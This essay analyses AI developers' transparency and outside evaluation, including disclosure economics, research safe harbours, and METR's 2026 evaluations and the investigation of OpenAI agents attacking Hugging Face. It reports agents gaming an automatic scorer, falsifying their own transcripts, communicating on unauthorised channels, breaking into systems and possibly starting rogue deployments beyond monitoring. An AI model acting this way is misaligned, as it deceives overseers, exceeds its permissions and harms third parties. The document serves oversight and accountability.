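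Companies are most willing to disclose what helps them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which readers need to know to distinguish ability from memorisation. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results attract customers, whereas publishing a risk could help someone sue. They also found that the models thought to have used the most computing power came from the most secretive developers, and they suspect that companies regard computing power as a competitive advantage.

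Wan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, since IBM couldn't have scored 95 if industry-wide pressure made openness impossible. IBM's score does show that openness is possible, but IBM isn't in the same race. It disclosed that the model it was scored on had cost about $10 million, far less than frontier models cost, and it sells mainly to other businesses. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on data, computing power and other inputs. IBM may care more about transparency, but it also has much less to lose if OpenAI learns how it trains a model.

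### Would more openness make the race safer?

A company's motive for secrecy doesn't determine whether the secrecy is harmful. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer depends on what the developer is open about, and he distinguishes between source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

He thinks most openness does good in the short term. Once somebody has an idea, others can use it at little extra cost, so publishing it spreads the benefits and speeds up progress. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep advanced AI to itself, and lets researchers outside the leading companies work on safety with up-to-date methods.

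Bostrom worries most about the period just before someone builds very powerful AI. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and knows of a precaution that would delay it by three months. It can take the precaution and still finish first. But if it has published its code and science all along, its lead may be only one month, and it must either skip the precaution or lose. Openness about capabilities might have a similar effect by showing rivals how close they are, as Armstrong and colleagues also found in their model.

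The argument holds only if the leader would use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic has promised to delay in some circumstances if it has a significant lead, so the argument partly applies to it. If a leader would instead use the time to get further ahead, secrecy would protect its profits without making anyone safer.

Gan's ideal case supports the opposite conclusion, because if everyone published immediately, there would be no reward for speed. The two arguments are compatible if partial openness is the dangerous kind, where developers share enough to keep rivals close but withhold enough to make a lead worth having. The industry works roughly this way now, though neither argument has had a real test.

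Bostrom is more favorable to openness about safety techniques and goals. A safety method that everyone can use reduces the danger whoever wins, and a developer that is open about its goals gives others less reason to fear its success. But safety methods can be commercially valuable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make it safer. According to the technical report, this made the model more factual and better behaved and had little effect on its exam scores. Customers want those qualities, so a company that publishes such a method gives away part of its product.

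Bostrom also points out that whether developers should share their work depends on whose interests count. Faster progress may save people alive now, for instance through better medicine, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations might accept a long delay for a small reduction in risk. He doesn't recommend secrecy as a general policy, and his analysis implies that a developer can open its safety practices to outsiders without publishing how to build its models, and that reasons for withholding the building methods don't by themselves justify withholding the safety practices.

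### When silence pays

Economists argue that a company with a good record should reveal it. Suppose AI developers differ in how careful they are, and customers and investors value care but can't observe it. If revealing the truth is free and nobody can lie, the most careful developer reveals its record, because otherwise people will assume it is average. The developers still silent are then less careful on average, so the best of them has a reason to reveal its record too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by revealing its record, and people can infer from its silence that it is the worst. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, published versions of this argument in 1981.

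AI developers don't disclose everything to outsiders. Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), explained how companies can stay silent when disclosure has a cost, for example because competitors can use the information. A silent company might have a bad record, or a decent one that isn't worth the cost of revealing. Outsiders can't tell which, so they don't assume the worst.

A small example makes this precise. Let *t* be a developer's quality, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that each developer earns whatever quality people expect it to have. Revealing costs *c*, so a developer that reveals ends up with *t* − *c*. If all developers below a certain *t* stay silent, their average quality is *t*/2, and each of them earns that. The developer exactly at the boundary does equally well either way, which means

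*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

Everyone below 2*c* stays silent.

| Cost of revealing (*c*) | Developers that stay silent | Average quality of the silent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except perhaps the very worst | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

If revealing its record costs 0.2, a developer of quality 0.3 ends up with 0.1 by revealing it and 0.2 by staying silent. When it stays silent, people treat it the same as the most careless developer in the market. At a cost of 0.5, even a perfect developer gains nothing by revealing its record, and people learn nothing from a developer's silence.

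Competition raises *c* because rivals can use what a developer discloses. Suppose each month of lead over the nearest rival is worth 0.1 on the same scale. A developer then loses 0.2 by disclosing information that saves the rival two months, and 40% of developers stay silent. If the information saves the rival five months, all of them stay silent. A month's lead would be worth more if the first developer to build AGI stood to gain lasting power. At 0.25 a month, all developers would stay silent even if the information saved a rival only two months.

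How much time a disclosure saves also depends on who reads it. A small university group might learn a great deal from a laboratory's training method but lack the computers to use it, while a close competitor could start using it the same week. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Former Meta employees told CNBC that Meta, a much richer competitor, quickly adopted some of the techniques DeepSeek had published for Llama 4, which Meta released that April.

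Disclosure also depends on how much customers value quality. If they pay half as much for a given improvement, the boundary moves from 2*c* to 4*c*, and at a cost of 0.2 the share of developers who stay silent doubles from 40% to 80%. This may be why developers publish far more about capabilities than about risks. Customers pay for a more capable model, but much of the benefit of a safer one goes to people who didn't buy it.

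Developers also gain if the public overestimates the cost of disclosure. In the table, the average quality of silent developers always equals that cost, *c*, so people think better of silent developers when they believe *c* is higher. Suppose the true cost is 0.2 but developers have persuaded everyone that it is 0.4. People will then value a silent developer at 0.4, and only developers with quality above 0.6 will gain by revealing it. The share of developers who stay silent rises from 40% to 60%, and their true average quality is only 0.3. A company therefore has a motive to exaggerate how much a rival or a criminal could learn from an evaluator's report, even if some of the danger is real.

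The example assumes that people know the developer has the information, but a company that never ran a risky test can truthfully say it has no results. It also assumes that people can verify and understand what the developer reveals. Transformer cites an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published biological tests of its o1-preview model but couldn't tell whether the model met the company's definition of "high risk", and who wasn't sure that OpenAI could tell either.

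A trusted auditor who sees everything but publishes only a conclusion can reduce the cost, because rivals learn less. If that lowered *c* from 0.2 to 0.05, the silent share would fall from 40% to 10%. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. But they point out that companies routinely show sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (people hired to break into their computer systems). Trade secrets are therefore a much better reason not to publish something than to keep all outsiders from seeing it.

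### Other reasons to refuse

Scrutiny takes time even when it reveals nothing to rivals. Staff must answer questions, find records and set up access, and they may be the same people trying to finish the next model. Companies had four weeks to prepare a report for the Transparency Index, and one declined to take part, saying its team was too busy. The lost time matters to a developer in a close race, although a large company could usually hire people to do this work.

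Legal risk also gives developers reason to keep their work private. Disclosing training data may help authors and publishers sue them, and Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A written finding that a model is dangerous could also become evidence that the company knew of the danger before someone got hurt. OpenAI, which faces lawsuits from California and Florida, therefore has reason to be careful about what an outside evaluator writes down. But the findings that carry the greatest legal risk are often the ones the public most needs.

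A bad report does more damage just before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic had reason to worry about this in the autumn of 2026, yet it let METR review its internal progress shortly before going public in November. Investors may well have welcomed METR's finding that this progress had sped up, so the review was a weak test of the company's willingness to hear bad news. DeepMind's reported refusal to publish unflattering comparisons is clearer evidence that reputation affects what developers publish.

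Theft is a more serious concern. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it and without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person or computer with access to the weights is another possible route for a thief. But many evaluations only require sending the model questions and reading its answers, and evaluators who need deeper access can work on the developer's own machines. The risk of theft is a reason to refuse to hand over a copy of the weights, but it has little bearing on whether evaluators should see meeting records or test results.

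Some findings are dangerous to publish. If an evaluator discovers a reliable way to make a model help with a biological weapon, publishing the method before the developer has fixed the problem could get people killed. Society may still need to know that the danger exists. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities closer to the time they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare. Disclosing early would also alert rivals to a model that the company hasn't released. One solution is to tell biosecurity experts and government officials first, and leave the method out of anything public.

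### Telling a security reason from a commercial one

Almost any secret can be described as a security matter, so a useful test is who could use the information. A thief could use details of an unrepaired flaw in the system that stores the weights, but would gain nothing from knowing how many employees work on safety, when a test began, or whether an executive overruled it. Technical details of a model are harder to classify. GPT-4's size and training method would have helped competitors, but they might also have helped a hostile state build a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding these details, and only Sutskever's remarks revealed which weighed more.

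Companies' own disclosures sometimes undermine their claim that security requires secrecy. Anthropic and Google both told the public enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the relevant point in the index, though both have cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think that such a disclosure reduces security little or not at all. If a company can describe its defences against theft in general terms, it should be able to describe its safety testing in general terms too.

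How long a developer keeps its work secret is another clue to its motive. A security restriction should end when the danger does, for instance after an engineer repairs the flaw. OpenAI tied the release of GPT-2 to what it learned about misuse. DeepMind's embargo instead lasts a fixed six months. A paper that would help terrorists would still help them after six months, but the commercial advantage of withholding it would have faded. This isn't conclusive, since a company might use the time to prepare defences, but it should then be able to say which ones.

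Withholding bad results while publishing good ones of the same kind is also evidence of a company's motives. A comparison that Gemini loses is no more useful to a criminal than one it wins, so if DeepMind blocked only the comparisons Gemini lost, security can't have been the reason.

The best way to judge a developer's motive is probably to see whether it will show the material to someone who can keep a secret and doesn't compete with it. A developer that sincerely fears misuse risks little by showing a dangerous result to a government institute whose staff handle classified information. A developer protecting a trade secret can do nearly the same by letting a few named people read documents at its offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. A developer that refuses even this may distrust the evaluator's security, which is sometimes reasonable when the evaluator is a small nonprofit.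 Otherwise, it more likely wants to save time or keep anyone from learning what the evaluator would find.

Outsiders can apply these tests only if they know that something is missing. A developer can say what kind of information it removed and why, and let the evaluator state publicly whether the reason was fair, without revealing the information itself. Developers and evaluators negotiated over terms like these in 2026, when the information in question included how fast the companies' unreleased models were improving. That information is commercially valuable and directly relevant to public safety, so a developer can have an honest reason to withhold it even when the public has an equally good reason to ask for it.

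## What access did outside evaluators get before the promises of September 2026?

In early 2024, anyone who tested a leading AI model for dangerous behaviour usually broke the developer's terms of service. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited users from provoking harmful answers or getting around a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to attempt. The companies wrote these terms to stop malicious users. But *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explained that the terms also let the companies close an honest researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, or take the researcher to court.

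Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests suggested that its image generator plagiarised existing images. Other researchers reacted by choosing tamer topics, sharing their findings only with close contacts, or testing Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had done such research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred altogether.

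Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two kinds of "safe harbour", or protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. For the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue a researcher who reported flaws promptly and kept the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. For the technical one, it would promise not to suspend such researchers' accounts and would let them appeal mistaken suspensions. Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance.

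Longpre and colleagues argue that pretending to be researchers wouldn't protect criminals, because the protection depends on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards. Anyone who misused a flaw would lose it. Several companies already protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws. But Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher who embarrassed them couldn't be sure of protection.

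Researchers made the same request in an open letter in March 2024. More than 200 had signed it when ReadWrite reported on it, and the Federation of American Scientists later counted over 350 signatories. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous. According to the Federation, most companies' terms still prohibited such research months later.

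In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a security company that helps businesses work with outside hackers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reported that they also promise not to sue the researcher, and to support the researcher if somebody else does. These are the main protections requested in the 2024 letter, but they apply only at companies that adopt them.

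Even a universal safe harbour would cover only models already available to the public. Outsiders who want to test an unreleased model or read internal records need an invitation. METR received several in 2026, and four of the resulting exercises show what developers were willing to allow before they made broader promises in September.

### One report on four rivals

In the first exercise, from February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.

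METR also drew on a separate project in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring of its agents, and found weaknesses. METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months.

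None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. METR had more independence than in some earlier evaluations, but each company could still remove or anonymise its own private information. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the exercise without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information.

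The option to leave silently probably made it easier for companies to join. It also made the list of participants less informative, because if a fifth company had started and then left after seeing a bad draft, readers wouldn't have found out.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies affected the design and the writing. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons presumably reassured the four competitors, who were showing their work to the same evaluator, but a customer or regulator who wanted to reward the most careful company would have needed them.

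### An evaluation that OpenAI had to approve

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. It tested the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, both over an online connection, and could read the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to the questionnaire from the earlier exercise and shared benchmark scores and reports of incidents inside the company. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

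METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the answer depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
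| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the general trend in AI progress. When an outside evaluator's own tests don't produce a reliable measurement, its conclusion depends more on the company's evidence, which it may be unable to check.

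METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Most of those agents ran on a different model, so the attack doesn't by itself show that METR's evaluation of Sol was wrong. But METR had judged OpenAI's ability to detect problems by the problems OpenAI had detected. METR also warned that an evaluation before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

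METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review was only meant to catch confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions or wording about risk as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". By METR's account, OpenAI didn't use this power here, but the agreement did not guarantee that it wouldn't do so if the results were less favourable.

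### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

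*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outsiders' account of these events. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them under contract. On July 29, they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

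The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording what an individual agent did and thought. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 other transcripts and a complete copy of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they couldn't reach confident conclusions. OpenAI then invited them back to clear up their questions about the data.

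Before returning, the investigators proposed a much broader set of records. OpenAI said this would take much longer to assemble, and chose to continue with the existing data as long as the report described the gaps. On the second visit, the investigators measured the gaps. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of activity. It then collected a fuller set and invited the investigators back again.

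| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant agent activity | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | About 30% | How agents reasoned and organised themselves, though important events might be missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | How the agents' joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified their own records |

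The estimates for the second and third visits aren't exactly comparable, because the estimate for the second covers only messages about the attack, while the estimate for the third covers all traffic on the board. The improvement is still very large. On the last visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them.

The best argument for the extra days is that the report would have missed the falsified records if the investigation had ended after two days as planned. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another, or had altered the result. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But the rest of the report relied mainly on the transcripts, so it was important to know that agents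 could tamper with them.

OpenAI was generous in other ways. The investigators spoke at some length with nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, but took no payment. OpenAI also raised their request limit tenfold, in the same summer that other testers complained of tight limits.

### What the investigators couldn't examine

The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation of such an incident needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got the interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts. They didn't get the training data, and they couldn't run the internal research model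 behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

The agreement also excluded several questions that a regulator would probably ask first: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had broken into the company's own systems, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. The investigators could examine events only from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI has disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after July 13. The company chose that end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, which is reasonable for a study of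 that attack but leaves out much of what happened to OpenAI itself.

The investigators had time to read only a small part of the evidence, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It made mistakes that they were slow to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't notice it lying deliberately, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it if it had. Faster access to the records would have eased this problem, though no team could have read everything by hand in six days.

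### Who controlled the text

OpenAI let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work but could redact any other private information. The two sides negotiated wording to mark what was missing. According to the investigators, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

Some of the marked gaps are significant. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details might have helped competitors, but might also have helped readers judge whether other models were likely to behave the same way.

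Between August 2 and August 24, OpenAI sent the investigators four rounds of comments or redactions. In response, they corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They published it on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which they hadn't seen. According to Fortune, their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. This concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for its openness. Investigators rarely admit this kind of pressure, and the admission makes the report more credible. But readers still can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if the investigators hadn't needed to be invited back.

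A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should compel companies to grant it after serious incidents. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI allowed second and third visits that it could have refused, and the report would have been much weaker without them.

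### Three weeks inside OpenAI's systems

While this investigation was going on, METR and Redwood were also running a pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI. Each had one researcher there from July 21 to August 11. CNA reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring of its agents.

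OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The company was expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, and the evaluators assessed it only as it existed up to July 21.

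Security is a good reason to keep most of the 61 pages private, but it doesn't justify hiding whether OpenAI removed anything from the summary. An attacker also wouldn't gain much if an outsider confirmed that the repairs worked. The evaluators in this pilot saw more of OpenAI's internal systems than those who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, but they could tell the public less.

### Scrutiny that depends on consent

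In all four exercises, the companies decided whether to let outsiders in. METR depends on them mainly for access, not money. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it can't get access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

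This pressure can affect even an evaluator who cares only about the public. Suppose publishing a criticism would do the public 1 unit of good but lower the chance of another invitation by ten percentage points. If the next investigation would do more than 10 units of good, the evaluator would do more good by leaving the criticism out. Such an evaluator would drop minor criticisms first, because serious ones are worth the risk. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report fits this pattern, since the unflattering claims it dropped were ones it considered weak and not very relevant.

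An invited evaluator's criticisms are therefore more trustworthy than its silence. METR had little to gain from OpenAI by reporting that 700 agents had joined an attack or that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. If a report doesn't mention a problem, the evaluator may have looked and found nothing, but it may also have lacked the data, agreed not to look, or decided the problem wasn't worth a dispute.

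A company that invites outside investigators also risks getting most of the bad publicity for problems its rivals share. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have set up unauthorised message boards too, yet the most detailed public account of such behaviour concerns OpenAI. That risk gives other companies a reason to keep investigators out. It was therefore reasonable for the investigators to worry about discouraging companies from inviting them, even though this worry gave OpenAI some influence over how they wrote.

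Investigators with legal power would not need to stay on good terms with a developer, but they may not get better evidence. California subpoenaed OpenAI and alleges that it received mostly public or redacted material. METR and Redwood had no legal power, but OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and its staff helped interpret them. California can, however, ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, a question the company excluded from the investigation it invited METR and Redwood to conduct.

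So far OpenAI hasn't punished METR for its findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI chose METR as one of four assessors for its next round of embedded evaluations. The investigators may have worried too much about losing future invitations, or their caution may be part of the reason OpenAI invited METR back.

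## Who decides what embedded evaluators may see and publish?

On September 12, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. This would have been a large change for OpenAI, because as recently as June its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about one of its models. The first detailed terms followed one to two months later. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what its chief executive promised, but OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators allow much less.

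### What Amodei and Altman promised

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) sets out a three-step plan for pacing AI development. The first step, the only one Anthropic could take alone, is for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (how well models behave as their developers intend). They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of the others.

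Under the essay's terms, evaluators would have a desk in Anthropic's offices, a badge, company computers and permissions comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could talk directly to staff and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as calling the evaluators "permanent" and saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

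Amodei wanted embedded evaluators because, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He compared the arrangement to banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its supervisors, Anthropic chooses its evaluators.

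Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman replied the same day, agreeing with Amodei about pacing and saying that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access. Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. It also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. This condition left OpenAI room to offer narrower access than Altman had promised, though it sounds like ordinary good practice. An employee who assesses risk can usually follow a problem from one system to the next without negotiating again.

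### When evidence of risk is also a trade secret

A person who knew about past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Training can teach a model to deceive people. For example, if the program that scores the model during reinforcement learning gives full marks for faked work, the model learns to fake work. To check for this, an evaluator has to read the tasks, the scoring rules and the model's reasoning as it worked on the tasks. A competitor could use the same material to copy much of the training method.

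The overlap is much smaller for some questions than for others:

| What an evaluator wants to know | Evidence that would help | What a rival could learn from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did training reward deception? | Training tasks, scoring rules and the model's reasoning | How to train a similar model |
| Is AI speeding up the company's research? | Scores of unreleased models and records of how staff use them | How strong the next model is, and which methods work |
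| Would the company notice an agent misbehaving? | Monitoring software and its past alarms | Little about building a better model, though an attacker might learn how to avoid detection |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | Test schedules, records of decisions and staff interviews | Possibly a release date, but little about how to build a model |

Developers who fear helping rivals therefore have good reason to be cautious about the top two questions, but that fear is a poor reason to refuse to discuss the last one. Amodei mentions that last question first when he describes what embedded evaluators are for.

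Redaction also can't solve the whole problem, because evaluators may remember what they have read even if they never publish it. They can also leak secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its computer systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Even a developer that trusts METR's staff may worry about storing its training records with a small nonprofit, which is a reason to keep the records on the developer's own machines.

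### The bargaining

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that by early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that published findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators who had worked inside one company would take its methods to another. One of the two people said the parties had discussed having employees observe the evaluators as they worked. They had also discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

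Both measures would make leaks less likely but would also weaken the evaluation somewhat. An engineer is less likely to mention a skipped safety check if a colleague from the legal department is listening. A ban on serving two companies would do the most harm if it applied to whole organisations. Earlier in the year, METR could write its report on four rivals only because all four let it in, and an evaluator limited to one developer would depend even more on that developer's goodwill. A ban that applied only to individuals would do less harm, since METR could send different staff to each company, but qualified people are scarce.

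Anthropic told Reuters that the claim that it sought significant control did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, so the claim may have been accurate about some. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company.

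OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This reply doesn't really contradict the two sources, because a company that decides which facts are confidential can have a lot of control over a report without approving every sentence. Reuters saw one contract, of a kind already in use, that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

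Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on October 5, the two people said, but by October 8 Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators. This account comes from a few unnamed people, and parties to a negotiation may describe it in their own favor. But Anthropic openly confirmed the stricter rule for newcomers, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control.

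That rule mattered for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic had named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Treating newcomers differently makes some sense, because an evaluator who doesn't know a company's systems can mistake something odd but harmless for a serious problem. But a right to comment would be enough for Anthropic to correct such mistakes, and a right to approve would also let it block an accurate report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

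### The evaluators' minimum conditions

The evaluators had published their own terms on September 18, six days after the promises. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) began with more than 100 signatures and had over 200 by October. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the chief executive of Transluce, Jacob Steinhardt, all in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

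- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and evidence, as well as the terms of their access. They can also go directly to the company's board. The redaction process has a time limit, and may protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
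- The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even if they reach some.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. The only exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

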